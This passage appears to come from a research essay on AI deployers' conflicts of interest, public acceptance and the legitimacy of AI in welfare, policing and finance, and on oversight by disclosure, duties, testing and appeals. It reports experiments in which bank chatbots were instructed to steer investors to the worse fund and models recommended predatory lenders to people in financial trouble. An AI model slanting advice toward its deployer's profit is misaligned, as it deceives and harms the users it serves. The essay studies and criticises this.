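Failing to adjust for the deployer is not always a mistake, because users who can check the advice don't need to know who gave it. A customer who asks a travel site's chatbot for the cheapest direct flight and then sees every fare can tell whether the site's commission has skewed the answer. In the fund experiment, the fees were on the screen and investors could compare them with two multiplications, so they could have protected themselves from either chatbot without considering who ran it.

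Some users can also make advice easier to check by asking for a table. *Just Ask for a Table* (2026) repeated the tests of sponsored recommendations on twelve models and found that this short request removed the preference for sponsored products in all of them. A side-by-side comparison leaves less room to favour one option. The request did not solve the problem of harmful sponsored products. In the original tests, nine of ten models recommended a predatory lender to people in financial trouble at least 60% of the time. Those people need to decide whether to borrow at all, and a comparison of lenders doesn't answer that question.

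Checking also requires some knowledge. When Jones and colleagues tested students on questions they felt sure about, an assistant in its first conversation, before it had any track record, persuaded 84% of them when it argued for the truth and 57% when it argued for a falsehood. People tend to seek advice when they are unsure, and on the questions the students were least sure about, an argument for the truth was no more persuasive than an argument for a falsehood.

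People who know very little have another reason to pay less attention to the deployer. If the variance of a customer's own error is 1,000 rather than 100, the best weight on unbiased advice is 0.98, and a bias of unknown direction with B = 75 lowers it only to 0.91. Even a self-interested source is worth following because its advice is so much better than the customer's own guess. The smaller investors were in roughly this position. This defends their choice to listen but doesn't excuse the bank, since the same customers would gain even more from an adviser with no stake in the answer.

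Users cannot check an AI's decision if it acts before they see it. Park, Varadarajan and colleagues (2026), in *Right Advice, Wrong Reasons*, asked 121 people which of three AI advisers they would use for various everyday tasks. Participants rejected all three in 12% of cases when the adviser would only be consulted, but in 38% when it would act for them. The choices were hypothetical, but they suggest that people grow more careful as they lose the chance to check. The study named no deployers, so it does not show whether people would be more likely to refuse an agent that moves their money if a bank deployed it than if a charity did.

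## Does public acceptance make a deployment legitimate?

Public acceptance can count in a deployment's favour, but it can't make the deployment legitimate by itself. People may approve of an AI system that an agency has no right to use, and an agency may be entitled to use one that most people dislike. Acceptance is also weak evidence of legitimacy when people know little about a system or cannot avoid it.

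### Believing in a right to decide and having one

A survey can measure perceived legitimacy, which is whether people believe an institution has the right to decide as it does, but it can't establish normative legitimacy, which is whether the institution has that right. Engel (2026), in *Legitimacy in the Age of Artificial Intelligence*, calls these the descriptive and prescriptive senses of the word.

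Philosophers disagree about what gives a government the right to decide. In Engel's summary, John Locke based it on people's actual consent, and John Rawls on hypothetical consent. H. L. A. Hart based it on fairness and reciprocity, and Joseph Raz on whether the government provides a real service to the people it governs. Public opinion matters most under Locke's account. Under Raz's, an agency could have authority over people who doubt its usefulness, as long as it helps them.

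The law can also require more than public approval. In Germany, the state needs explicit permission in a statute before it interferes with anyone's freedom or property. If an agency there used AI to cut people's benefits without such permission, a favourable opinion poll would not replace it.

Most research on legitimacy is about governments, because they can impose decisions on people who never agreed to deal with them. A bank's customers have usually signed a contract and can often leave, so their acceptance comes closer to consent.

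### A say, a procedure and a result

Political scientists distinguish three sources of legitimacy. Input legitimacy depends on who had a say in a decision, throughput legitimacy on how the institution made it, and output legitimacy on what it achieved.

*With AI through the energy crisis?* (Lünich, Roth and Starke, 2026) measured all three. In the summer of 2022, 1,205 Germans read about one of two ways to choose sites for wind turbines. In one, a citizens' council shortlisted the sites, and in the other, an AI proposed them using data that included local acceptance of wind power. A public authority made the final decision in both. Respondents then rated the process on five-point scales.

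| Source of legitimacy | What respondents rated | Council minus AI | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Input | Whether people like them could influence the decision | +0.23 | 0.12 to 0.34 |
| Throughput | Whether the process was fair, satisfactory and appropriate | +0.01 | −0.09 to 0.11 |
| Output | Whether it would achieve its goals, such as a secure energy supply | −0.01 | −0.10 to 0.08 |
| Output | Whether they accepted and agreed with the decision | +0.06 | −0.05 to 0.17 |

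The AI version scored lower only on input. That difference may have little to do with AI, because the AI version also lacked a citizens' council, as Lünich and colleagues acknowledge. In an earlier experiment, *Artificial Intelligence for EU Decision-Making* (2020), people rated decisions that relied on AI alone lowest on all three sources, but a mix of humans and AI matched the EU's existing arrangements on process and outcome.

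It can be hard to tell whether people value having a say or getting the result they prefer. Engel describes a laboratory experiment in which participants earned money, paid 30% of it in tax and could pay extra to influence which organisation received the tax. They paid more when they got more influence. But most correctly expected the other participants to favour organisations that they themselves found acceptable. Engel and two co-authors concluded that participants wanted a say mainly to get the result they preferred.

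Each source also has a normative counterpart, which respondents can misjudge. They can believe they had a say when nobody read their comments, or that a procedure was fair when it was biased.

### A welfare agency looks for fraud

Amsterdam piloted an algorithm called Smart Check on applications for social assistance. According to the Dutch government's algorithm register, it used 15 pieces of data to select applications for further investigation, and an employee then checked them. The city had also tested the algorithm for bias on characteristics such as age and nationality. Lighthouse Reports, MIT Technology Review and Trouw found that the city had followed emerging best practice and spent heavily, but the system was still neither fair nor effective when piloted on real applications.

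A resident who read the register entry could reasonably have approved of Smart Check because the procedure looked careful, but would have been wrong about the result.

Suppose a city keeps such a system after a failed pilot and publishes only how quickly it processes applications. The system flags many honest applicants, who are given no reasons and cannot appeal. Of the city's 1,000 adults, 100 claim benefits. If 25% of the claimants and 65% of the other 900 adults approve of the system, 610 people, or 61%, support it. The system then has majority support even though it fails on both procedure and result, and three-quarters of the people it assesses reject it.

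Suppose instead that the city council authorises a better system after consulting claimants. Staff explain every investigation, an independent reviewer corrects mistakes, and an audit shows that fewer honest applicants are investigated than before. Most residents still oppose it because they remember the Dutch childcare benefits scandal, which brought down the government in 2021 after a biased algorithm helped officials wrongly accuse thousands of families of fraud. Their suspicion is understandable, but it concerns a different system. Unless legitimacy requires people to actually consent to each new system, this deployment has a much better claim to it than the first.

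Welfare claimants are less willing than other people to let an AI decide on benefits, though the gap is smaller than in the invented example. In *Heterogeneous preferences and asymmetric insights for AI use among welfare claimants*, Dong, Bonnefon and Rahwan (2025) asked 987 US adults about AI that would decide on benefits one to six weeks faster than public servants but wrongly reject more claims. Some rated their own preference from 0 (definitely a public servant) to 100 (definitely the AI), and claimants averaged 5.9 points lower than non-claimants. Others predicted the other group's answers, and non-claimants overestimated claimants' willingness by 6.4 points.

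In a British version with 1,462 people, about half of whom claimed Universal Credit, claimants' willingness averaged 5.7 points lower than non-claimants'. Non-claimants overestimated claimants' willingness by 4.2 points, even though they could earn money for accurate guesses. Knowing a claimant personally didn't noticeably improve their guesses. A majority that tries to consider claimants' interests may therefore still misjudge what claimants want.

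### The case for counting acceptance

Many choices in the design of an AI system have no technically correct answer. An engineer can measure delays and errors but can't calculate how many more wrongful rejections are worth accepting to save a week. On average, Dong and colleagues' American participants would tolerate an increase of 2.4 percentage points for each week saved, and their British participants would tolerate 5 points. If officials ignore what the public would accept, they impose their own values. On this argument, public acceptance helps make one trade-off more legitimate than another.

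The argument that public acceptance makes a deployment legitimate is strongest when the people affected have the most influence. In a third experiment, Dong and colleagues asked 800 Americans to choose between pairs of AI systems. Claimants gave speed about half as much weight as non-claimants did, but gave wrongful rejections nearly the same weight. An agency that designed its system around average opinion would therefore value speed more than its claimants do.

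Acceptance also affects whether a deployment works. Dong and colleagues warn that people who fear a false accusation of fraud may not apply for benefits. The agency could then fail to help people entitled to money, even if its algorithm judged every application correctly. Engel adds that people's willingness to follow rules depends heavily on how they feel the authorities have treated them.

People who think public acceptance helps make a deployment legitimate can hold that the deployment must also be lawful and fair. On this view, acceptance strengthens a lawful and fair deployment's claim to legitimacy but is not enough by itself.

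### Accepting what people cannot inspect or refuse

Acceptance matters morally because it resembles consent. But people can consent only if they know what they are agreeing to and can say no. A claimant with no other income may not know that an algorithm has scored the application, and could avoid the score only by giving up the money. That claimant's cooperation is weak evidence that the agency has the right to use the algorithm. Starling's customers can ignore its assistant, so their decision to use it is stronger evidence that the deployment is legitimate.

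Institutions can also produce the acceptance they cite. Engel notes that the public often doesn't know how well it is governed, that governments routinely manage how people see them, and that AI could help them tailor their messages to each person. If belief alone created legitimacy, a good advertising campaign could give an agency a right it previously lacked.

Public acceptance may reflect people's view of the deployer rather than of the system. *Perceptions of AI Across Sectors* (2025), a review of research on public attitudes, cites a study in Thailand in which trust in government AI depended largely on trust in the government overall. A government's popularity could therefore affect whether people accept its AI system, regardless of how good the system is.

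Some writers set standards for legitimacy that don't depend on public opinion. *Regulating for AI Legitimacy* (2026) argues that a public agency must be accurate, but must also act openly, give reasons for its decisions and allow others to review them. *Artificial Intelligence and the Political Legitimacy of Global Governance* concludes that handing certain kinds of decision to AI would harm political legitimacy.

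The British experiment by Dong and colleagues shows why such standards can't simply follow public opinion. Some participants read that claimants could ask a human to reconsider a rejection. They believed this, but it did not significantly change their willingness to let the AI decide. An agency interested only in acceptance could conclude that appeals were a waste of money, even though they matter to people whose claims the AI wrongly rejects.

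This objection shows that public acceptance is not enough to make a deployment legitimate, but acceptance can still count. The objection applies to acceptance that is uninformed or forced, and it gives less reason to discount rejection. When claimants object to a system they cannot avoid, a lack of alternatives does not explain their view, although they may still be misinformed. How much acceptance should count therefore depends partly on how it changes when people learn more.

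### How using AI changes trust in an institution

Simply learning that an institution uses AI may change how people view it. Collins and Jones (2023), in *Effect of Artificial Intelligence on Social Trust in American Institutions*, tested this with very short online surveys between July 2020 and April 2021. Each respondent rated, from 1 to 7, how much they trusted the people in charge of one type of institution "to do what is best for society". Some read only the institution's name, while others read that it used "Artificial Intelligence systems". Between 730 and 873 people answered each version.

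| Institution | Trust, AI not mentioned | Trust, uses AI | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Police precincts | 4.53 | 3.73 | −0.80 |
| Companies | 3.76 | 3.34 | −0.42 |
| Hospitals | 4.38 | 4.02 | −0.36 |
| Government agencies | 3.05 | 3.24 | +0.19 |

All four differences were statistically significant. This design includes a comparison without AI, which the sheriff and FBI experiment lacked, so it can separate distrust of the police from distrust of police AI. Americans trusted the police more than hospitals when the question didn't mention AI, but mentioning AI lowered trust in the police by 0.44 points more than it lowered trust in hospitals.

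Collins and Jones call the rise for government agencies puzzling and suggest that Americans may trust the government even less than they trust AI. The evidence for this rise is weaker than the evidence for the three falls (p < 0.05, compared with p < 0.001).

The penalties were not all specific to AI. Trust in companies fell slightly further, to 3.29, when respondents read that the companies trained workers to recognise implicit bias. For the police, however, AI reduced trust more than any of the four other tools tested. The wording may also have changed which organisations people pictured. In 2020, "Companies that use Artificial Intelligence systems" might have suggested social media firms. The questions were also short and did not explain what the AI did.

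### Efficiency first, risks later

The British experiment in *Artificial Intelligence in Government* gave people much more detail. The paper draws on principal-agent theory, which studies what happens when one party (the principal) hands a task to another (the agent) that it can't fully supervise. It identifies three risks when governments delegate work to AI. Officials may lose the expertise to take the work back (dependency), citizens may be unable to challenge decisions (contestability), and nobody may understand how the system reaches its decisions (assessability).

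Each of the 1,198 participants read descriptions of tax, welfare and bail decisions. For each type of decision, the researchers randomly chose one of the five versions in the table below. After each description, participants rated from 1 to 7 how much they trusted government and how strongly they felt that citizens were losing control.

| Version | Trust in government | Sense of losing control |
|---|---|---|
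| Human officials | 3.21 | 4.14 |
| AI with benefits | 3.71 | 4.50 |
| AI with benefits and dependency | 2.70 | 5.43 |
| AI with benefits and no effective challenge | 2.76 | 5.36 |
| AI with benefits and opaque decisions | 2.66 | 5.43 |

When people read only about the benefits, they trusted the government more but also felt less in control. Reading about any of the three risks lowered trust below its level with human officials, and between 65.6% and 70.5% of people then wanted the state to use less AI. The researchers describe a pattern they call "failure by success", in which early efficiency gains win support, the government expands its use of AI, and support falls once the problems become visible. The experiment did not follow anyone over time, but if they are right, a survey taken at launch is a poor guide to what people will accept later.

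The results are weaker for welfare alone. The AI's benefits raised trust by 0.67 points, more than in the other two areas. Trust was clearly lower than with human officials only when the AI's decisions were opaque (by 0.40 points, 95% interval 0.15 to 0.66). The falls of 0.24 points for dependency and 0.20 for contestability were not statistically significant. The sense of losing control still rose by more than a point in each case. People may have been more forgiving of the AI because the description of human officials included delays of four to six weeks and hardship for applicants.

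That description also means that the experiment doesn't isolate the effect of AI. Participants compared slow, error-prone officials with a fast machine, so trust may have risen because the service was faster. The risk versions used strong language too, and one said that the tax authority was "at the mercy of the AI system". They also described a worse deployment, with undetected errors or almost no human review, rather than just adding facts about the same one. People who lost trust may therefore have been responding sensibly to bad government, and no version described human officials with similar faults.

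Still, these participants reacted strongly to faults that the Americans in the policing experiment seemed barely to notice, perhaps because the British descriptions included the consequences, such as staff being unable to find the cause of an error.

### Information that changes views for days

Reading about AI can have effects that outlast the survey. In an experiment that began in February 2023, 1,502 American online workers gave their views on using algorithms instead of people for government decisions. A few days later they did a paid task, rating eight expert comments, and four to seven days after that they completed a final survey. Seven of the eight comments were favourable to AI for one group and unfavourable for another, while a third group read about fashion. The final survey came from an apparently unrelated employer so that workers would not connect it with the task.

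Workers who had read favourable comments were 12 percentage points more likely than those who had read about fashion to support using AI to decide where to step up enforcement against illegal construction. Those who had read unfavourable comments were 8 points less likely than the fashion group to support it. Views on using AI to allocate food stamps also shifted, but views on using it in parole decisions hardly did. Across all the decisions, favourable comments moved support by only about 0.04 points on the study's standardised index.

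Workers who had been sceptical of AI became more favourable after reading about its advantages, which suggests that they did not just pick out the comments they already agreed with. Their own experience had less influence. The researchers told workers, at random, that either an algorithm or a staff member had assigned their task. Those told it was an algorithm were less satisfied and put in less effort, but their support for government algorithms did not change.

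The findings support both sides of the argument about acceptance. They suggest that public opinion about AI can respond to reasons, which strengthens the case for consulting it. But the comments were deliberately one-sided, and a deployer that controls what people hear about its system could shift opinion in the same way. The final survey came within days, so the effect may have faded later.

### Blame when an official follows the algorithm

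Legal scholars have worried that officials could use algorithms to escape responsibility. A judge who rejects a risk score must explain why, while one who follows it can blame the software if the decision turns out badly. If the public accepted that excuse, nobody would be held responsible for the decision.

Two US experiments found no sign that public acceptance makes a deployment legitimate. In both, participants read about a judge who gave probation to a repeat drunk driver, and the driver then killed a pedestrian in another crash. In different versions, the judge decided alone, followed an algorithm that recommended probation, or rejected one that recommended prison. The first experiment also included versions with advice from a probation officer, alone or combined with the algorithm.

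In the first experiment, which pooled two samples of 923 and 1,842 people, participants blamed the judge more for following the algorithm than for deciding alone, by 9% of the blame scale. Rejecting the algorithm raised blame by 6%. Advice from the probation officer had similar effects, so people didn't seem to treat the algorithm as a special kind of adviser. In the second experiment, with about 1,400 people, the differences were in the same direction but smaller and not statistically significant. Together, the results suggest that an algorithm doesn't shield a judge from blame.

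Participants in the second experiment who thought the judge should have relied more on personal judgement also assigned more blame. This fits the Dutch finding that people hold public bodies as responsible for an algorithm's discrimination as for an employee's. People seem to expect someone in authority to make the decision, even when software helps.

The scenario covered only one kind of mistake, the release of a dangerous person. When a fraud-detection system makes a mistake, the victim is typically an honest claimant who loses money, which is less visible than a fatal crash. The public might blame an official less for that mistake, or never hear of it.

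## What should oversight do if people do not adjust to the deployer?

If people follow advice from a self-interested bank's chatbot as readily as advice from a neutral one, an overseer has to make the adjustment for them. Rules and tests that change what the system recommends look most promising, because they can protect users who never think about the deployer. Disclosure and appeals depend more on what users notice. The evidence for this ranking is uneven. Researchers have tested disclosure directly, but they have mostly studied certificates and regulation by asking whether these raise trust.

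| Approach | Failure it addresses | What users must do for it to work |
|---|---|---|
| Disclosure | Users don't know who runs the system or who profits | Notice it and work out what it implies |
| Duties on the deployer | The deployer gains by serving users badly | Nothing, if an overseer enforces the duty |
| Independent testing | Outsiders can't tell a good system from a bad one | Nothing, if failing systems stay off the market |
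| Human review and appeal | The system gets an individual case wrong | For an appeal, spot the mistake and challenge it |

### Raising acceptance and making it warranted

Oversight can affect both how willing people are to accept a system and whether the system deserves their acceptance. A bank that adds a "regulated" badge to its chatbot may gain customers' trust without improving its advice. If a regulator instead makes the bank stop recommending overpriced funds, customers are better off even if they never hear about the rule. Scharowski's dissertation on trust in AI treats calibrated distrust as a goal alongside calibrated trust, and by that standard good oversight of a bad system should lower people's acceptance of it.

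In *AI, trust, and the war room*, Lushenko (2026) measured how oversight affects trust by asking senior officers at the US Army and Naval War Colleges in October 2023 to rate fictional military AI systems. Each officer saw nine descriptions of systems that differed in nine attributes, including whether they faced no regulation, US regulation or international regulation. On a scale from 0 to 1, international regulation raised trust by 0.09 compared with no regulation, or about a third of a point on the original five-point scale. Average trust was almost the same under US regulation (0.66) as under international regulation (0.67).

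The descriptions stated the system's precision and civilian casualties separately from its regulation, so the officers trusted a regulated system more even when its stated performance was the same. This could be reasonable if they expected regulation to prevent faults that the description didn't mention, but the experiment can't show whether it would. The highest level of civilian casualties affected trust more than regulation did, lowering it by 0.31.

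Unlike most of the public, these officers may one day manage such systems, and Lushenko suggests that international rules might also help spread the blame if something goes wrong. Kreps and colleagues found that ordinary Americans hardly cared who regulated an AI system, but their experiment did not include an unregulated one. Both results would make sense if people care more about whether a system is regulated than about who regulates it.

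### Disclosing who runs the system and who profits

A bank could state beside each recommendation that it runs the chatbot and earns more if the customer picks fund A. A police force could publish what its system does and who supplied it, and tell people when it has affected their case.

EU law requires much less of most chatbots. The AI Act's transparency rules have applied since 2 August 2026, according to the European Commission's *Timeline for the Implementation of the EU AI Act*. Greubel and colleagues point out that these rules generally require companies to tell users that they are dealing with an AI, but not whose interests it serves.

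In the persuasion experiments, vague disclosures had little effect, but publishing a campaign chatbot's instructions roughly halved its influence on opinions. In a useful disclosure, the deployer would therefore say which way it wants to push the user.

It could also make the advice easier to check. Greubel and colleagues describe a shortcut for comparing the two funds in their experiment:

approximate fee share = final fee + (purchase fee / amount invested)

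For someone who invests 100 units, this comes to 11% for fund A (9% + 2/100) and 9% for fund B (3% + 6/100), so B is better. With 45 units, it is 13.4% for A and 16.3% for B, so A is better. The shortcut always gives the right answer with the fees in this experiment, though it would not with every pair of fees. An investor who saw these two percentages would not need to know anything about the bank. Greubel and colleagues did not test whether showing them would improve people's choices.

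The main objection to disclosure is that it leaves users to protect themselves while the deployer carries on as before. This is a particular problem with police systems, because a suspect can't switch to another force. But disclosure can help people other than users. A regulator could use a list of each bank's commissions to decide which chatbots to test first, and a defence lawyer who knows that police used facial recognition can ask how reliable the match was. Disclosure is therefore more useful for supporting other kinds of oversight than for replacing them.

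### Banning bad recommendations

A duty on the deployer addresses the conflict of interest directly. Greubel and colleagues propose a narrow rule for cases in which two available products offer equivalent benefits and one never pays more than the other. A firm could not recommend the worse product unless it documented something about the customer that made that product the better choice.

A bank could automate this check. In the experiment, fund A is better whenever the amount invested is below a threshold, which depends on each fund's purchase fee (β) and final fee (α):

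threshold = [βB(1 − αB) − βA(1 − αA)] / (αA − αB) = (6 × 0.97 − 2 × 0.91) / (0.09 − 0.03) ≈ 66.7

The bank's software could compare the customer's amount with this threshold and block the chatbot from recommending the wrong fund.

Greubel and colleagues did not test such a rule, but their results allow a rough estimate of its effect. Requiring the bank's chatbot to always promote the better fund would raise the share of investors who choose well from about 63% to 90%. The bank might respond by switching the chatbot off whenever the rule blocked the fund it wanted to sell. Half the investors would then choose alone, and about 77% overall would choose well. The 90% and 77% estimates assume that the check never fails and that people with real savings would behave like the study's participants, who had a few pence at stake.

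Much of the necessary law already exists for investments. MiFID II, the EU's main law on investment services, requires firms that give investment advice, with or without AI, to act in the client's best interests, manage conflicts of interest and consider whether an equivalent product would suit the client. It also bans incentives for staff to recommend one product when another would serve the client better. Greubel and colleagues want regulators to clarify that a similar limit applies to programming an AI to favour a product. But a chatbot that recommends a fund provider rather than a particular fund may fall outside the legal definition of investment advice.

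US brokers who make recommendations to ordinary customers can't satisfy their main conduct rule, Regulation Best Interest, through disclosure alone. Their regulator has said that recommending the more expensive of two otherwise equal products is not in a customer's best interest.

A ban on clearly worse products would cover few cases, because real products are rarely so easy to rank. One fund may cost more but carry less risk, and a bank could design its products to avoid direct comparison. The broader duty to act in the client's interest has to cover these cases, but enforcing it takes more judgement. Greubel and colleagues therefore want firms to record what they recommended and which alternatives they considered. They also suggest that unusually low customer satisfaction could trigger an audit. This would be a weak signal, since bad advice lowered investors' satisfaction only slightly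 in the experiment.

A police force earns no commission, so the equivalent duty would limit what it may use a system for. A city could let police use facial recognition to search for a named suspect but forbid them from scanning everyone at a protest. An outside body would have to check the force's records, because people might never know that the police had scanned them.

### What EU law will require of deployers

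The AI Act places duties of this kind on deployers of high-risk systems, and the European Commission's *Article 26* page gives the full text. A deployer must follow the provider's instructions, assign competent people to oversee the system, and make sure that any input data it controls are relevant and sufficiently representative. It must also monitor the system, keep its automatic logs for at least six months, and tell people when it uses the system to make or help make decisions about them. A deployer that has reason to think the system poses certain serious risks must stop using it and alert the provider and the authorities.

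Police face extra limits when they use facial recognition or similar tools on recorded material to search for a suspect. They need authorisation from a court or another independent authority, either in advance or within 48 hours, except for the initial identification of a potential suspect based on objective facts linked to the offence. If the authority refuses, they must stop and delete the personal data linked to the search. They can't use these tools for untargeted searches, and they must report their use every year.

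None of the Article 26 duties applies yet. The European Union postponed them in an amendment that took effect in July 2026. According to Data Protection Report's *The EU AI Act when does it become enforceable now* (2026), the delay will give the EU's standards committee time to publish technical standards.

| Rule | Date |
|---|---|
| Users must know that they are dealing with an AI | Since 2 August 2026 |
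| Duties on deployers of stand-alone high-risk systems | From 2 December 2027 |
| Duties on deployers of high-risk AI built into regulated products | From 2 August 2028 |
| Deadline for older high-risk systems intended for public authorities | 2 August 2030 |

The rules are lenient on older systems. If a bank starts using a high-risk system before December 2027, the high-risk rules will apply to that system only if its design later changes significantly. A police force with an older system has until August 2030 to comply.

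The Act also covers banks less fully than police. National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026) includes credit assessment and law enforcement among the stand-alone high-risk uses. But Greubel and colleagues point out that the Act's list does not expressly include personalised investment advice, so a bank's loan-scoring system could be high-risk while its chatbot that advises on funds is not. The Act's ban on manipulative AI might cover the chatbot, but only if it seriously impaired customers' decisions and caused significant harm.

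Even for high-risk systems, Article 26 mostly requires deployers to be careful and does not require them to put users' interests first. A bank could follow the instructions, keep the logs and still favour its own products, so other laws have to deal with the conflict of interest.

### Independent testing and certification

Customers can't easily judge how a chatbot treats other customers, but an independent tester can. The tester could pose as hundreds of customers with different savings and check each recommendation against the best available product. For a police system, the tester could compare its predictions with the outcomes of past cases and look for higher error rates in some groups. But officers record more crime in neighbourhoods they patrol more heavily, so a system that repeats this pattern in their records may look accurate.

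The tester has to examine the system as the deployer runs it. The bank's chatbot gave bad advice because of its instructions, so certifying the underlying model alone would not have exposed the problem. Reading the conversations might not have revealed it either. The experiment's chatbots discussed fees in 90.8% of conversations, compared with 80.5% for human advisers, even though half of the chatbots' recommendations, chosen at random, steered people towards the worse fund. To catch those recommendations, a tester would have to calculate which fund was better.

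*Closing the AI Trust Gap* (2026) makes a related case for independent certification based on results. It argues that in high-stakes uses, a deployer should have to show that a system produces good outcomes as well as avoiding harm.

Experiments have produced conflicting results on whether certificates raise trust. Tausch, Wischnewski and colleagues (2025), in *Formal verification for robo-advisors*, asked 520 people to imagine investing inherited money through an online bank. One group read that a reliable agency had certified the bank's automated adviser as unbiased, a second read that a mathematical proof showed it took their preferences into account, and a third read neither. A fourth group had a certified human adviser. These differences had almost no effect on people's trust or on how much they said they would invest. Learning whether an investment had succeeded or failed affected trust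 much more, even though a single result can be largely due to luck.

*In seal we trust* (Wischnewski, Krämer and colleagues, 2024) likewise found that seals generally did not affect trust in an AI system, but did raise it among people who trusted the institution that issued them. Participants most wanted seals based on mathematical verification, which they understood least. By contrast, *Certification labels for trustworthy AI* (Scharowski and colleagues, 2023) concluded from interviews and a survey of 302 people that labels can communicate trustworthiness effectively.

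A certificate could also raise trust in systems that don't deserve it. If people respond mainly to the issuer's name, they may trust a bad system as much as a good one once a respected institution has approved both. Tausch and colleagues couldn't test this because the advisers in their study were imaginary and had no actual performance to compare with people's trust in them.

The risk depends on how strict the test is. Suppose 70 out of 100 chatbots give sound advice, and a strict tester passes 95% of the sound ones and 10% of the unsound ones. About 67 sound chatbots and 3 unsound ones then get certificates, so 96% of certified chatbots are sound. If a lax tester passes the same share of sound chatbots but 80% of the unsound ones, 24 unsound chatbots get certificates and only 73% of certified chatbots are sound, barely more than the 70% before testing. A customer who trusts both certificates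 equally will trust the lax tester's far too much.

A certificate can also be accurate but cover the wrong thing. Formal verification proves that a system has a stated property for every possible input. Tausch and colleagues give the example of an adviser that always recommends low-risk investments to people who want to avoid risk. Such an adviser could still pick the low-risk fund with the highest fees every time, unless the proof also covered fees.

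A tester paid by the deployer has a reason to be lenient, and a deployer can shop around for an easy test. *Filling gaps in trustworthy development of AI* (2021) argues that audits can support trust only if people trust the auditors and failure has real consequences. A regulator could meet both conditions by choosing the tester itself and barring systems that fail. Customers would then be safer whether or not they looked for a certificate.

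Researchers could measure whether certificates make trust more accurate by giving participants advice from either a good chatbot or a bad one, and randomly choosing who sees a certificate showing the chatbot's result on a real test. If the certificate works, people who see it should rely more on the good chatbot and less on the bad one than people who don't. If it raises reliance on both, it makes the bad chatbot more dangerous.

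### Human review and the right to appeal

Even a well-tested system will get some cases wrong. A bank could let customers ask a human adviser to review the chatbot's recommendation, and compensate customers the chatbot had misled. A police force could require an officer to check a facial recognition match before an arrest, and let the suspect challenge it before someone outside the investigation. Article 26 of the EU AI Act will require deployers of high-risk systems to give human overseers the training and authority they need, but it doesn't create a right to appeal.

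The officers in Lushenko's study trusted systems more when humans and AI shared control (an average of 0.68) than when the system was fully autonomous (0.59). They also trusted manually operated systems less than those with shared control, so more human involvement did not always raise trust.

Experimental results on appeals are mixed. A right of appeal made people in Britain more likely to choose a visa system, but not significantly more willing to let an AI decide on welfare. *Fair and Responsible AI* (2021) summarises research in which a legitimate way to contest a decision made the process seem fairer. People also thought the process was less fair when the original decision-maker heard the appeal than when someone new did.

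The same paper reports that social media users who challenged the removal of their posts complained of unclear instructions, no reply and no access to a human. A deployer might therefore gain acceptance by announcing an appeal process that corrects few mistakes.

Appeals also can't correct errors that nobody contests. Suppose a system wrongly flags 100 people. If 40 of them realise the mistake, half of those appeal and 60% of the appeals succeed, only 12 of the 100 errors are corrected. An investor who ends up in the worse fund may never appeal, because the investment can still grow. If an algorithm marks a neighbourhood for extra patrols, a resident may have no individual decision to appeal against.

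Random checks can find mistakes that nobody has reported. Nesta, a British innovation charity, reports that participants in public discussions about Magic Notes, an AI note-taking tool for social workers, wanted councils to carry out spot checks and managers to review the quality of its work. They also gave weight to pilot studies in which 93% of social workers valued the tool and wanted to keep it. That figure measures whether staff accepted the tool, not whether its notes were accurate. Groups that included people who used social care were more likely to worry about accuracy, although a poll had found no significant difference between their views and those of the general public.

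A human reviewer may also approve whatever the system suggests. Overseers can test for this by planting known errors among the cases and counting how many the reviewers catch. If reviewers miss most of them, adding a human makes the process look safer without making it much safer.

### How much accuracy would people give up for safeguards?

Safeguards can have drawbacks, for instance if a model that is easy to explain makes more mistakes than a complex one. In *Determinants of Citizen Acceptability of Predictive Tools in Children’s Social Care*, Bogiatzis-Gibbons (2025) designed a conjoint experiment to measure how much accuracy British adults would give up for safeguards. In the experiment's scenario, a local council uses a computer program to help social workers decide which reports about children to investigate. Bogiatzis-Gibbons notes that the UK has a regulator for official statistics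 but no equivalent for public bodies' predictive models.

Participants read that, of every 100 children, social workers alone make the right decision for 80, miss 10 who are at risk, and wrongly investigate 10 who are safe. They then choose between two programs in each of six pairs. A seventh pair repeats the first in reverse order to check whether participants answer consistently.

Each program prevents between 0 and 10 of each kind of mistake. The programs also differ in how much the public can learn about them, whether parents and social workers can see the reasons for a prediction, and whether the program makes a recommendation or a preliminary decision that stands unless a social worker overrides it.

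The analysis gives each program a score based on participants' choices. In simplified form:

score = a × fewer children missed + b × fewer children wrongly investigated + c × safeguard

Dividing c by a gives the number of additional missed children per 100 that people would accept in exchange for the safeguard. If a were 0.10 and c were 0.30 (both invented), people would accept three more missed children per 100 in exchange for a public explanation of the program. If b were 0.05, they would accept six more wrongful investigations. The design separates two kinds of error that a single accuracy figure would combine.

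The study's registration, *Public Attitudes Towards AI in Children's Social Care* (Bogiatzis-Gibbons, 2025), was last updated in July 2025 and lists no results. The planned sample of 2,211 people could reliably detect a difference of 3 to 3.9 percentage points in how often people choose a program. That may be too small a sample to measure weak preferences for safeguards, since hiding an algorithm's details changed choices by only about 3 points in the visa experiment.

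Earlier medical experiments do not support a clear prediction. Bogiatzis-Gibbons cites one by van der Veer and colleagues in which accuracy had the largest effect, and another by Ploug and colleagues in which people cared more about human involvement and explanations than about accuracy. Ploug and colleagues described accuracy only in words, such as "somewhat better" than a doctor, which may have made it seem less important.

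Bogiatzis-Gibbons also planned to compare participants who trust councils and social workers with those who don't. But the deployer is always a local council, so the experiment can't show whether people would demand stronger safeguards from a company running the same program.
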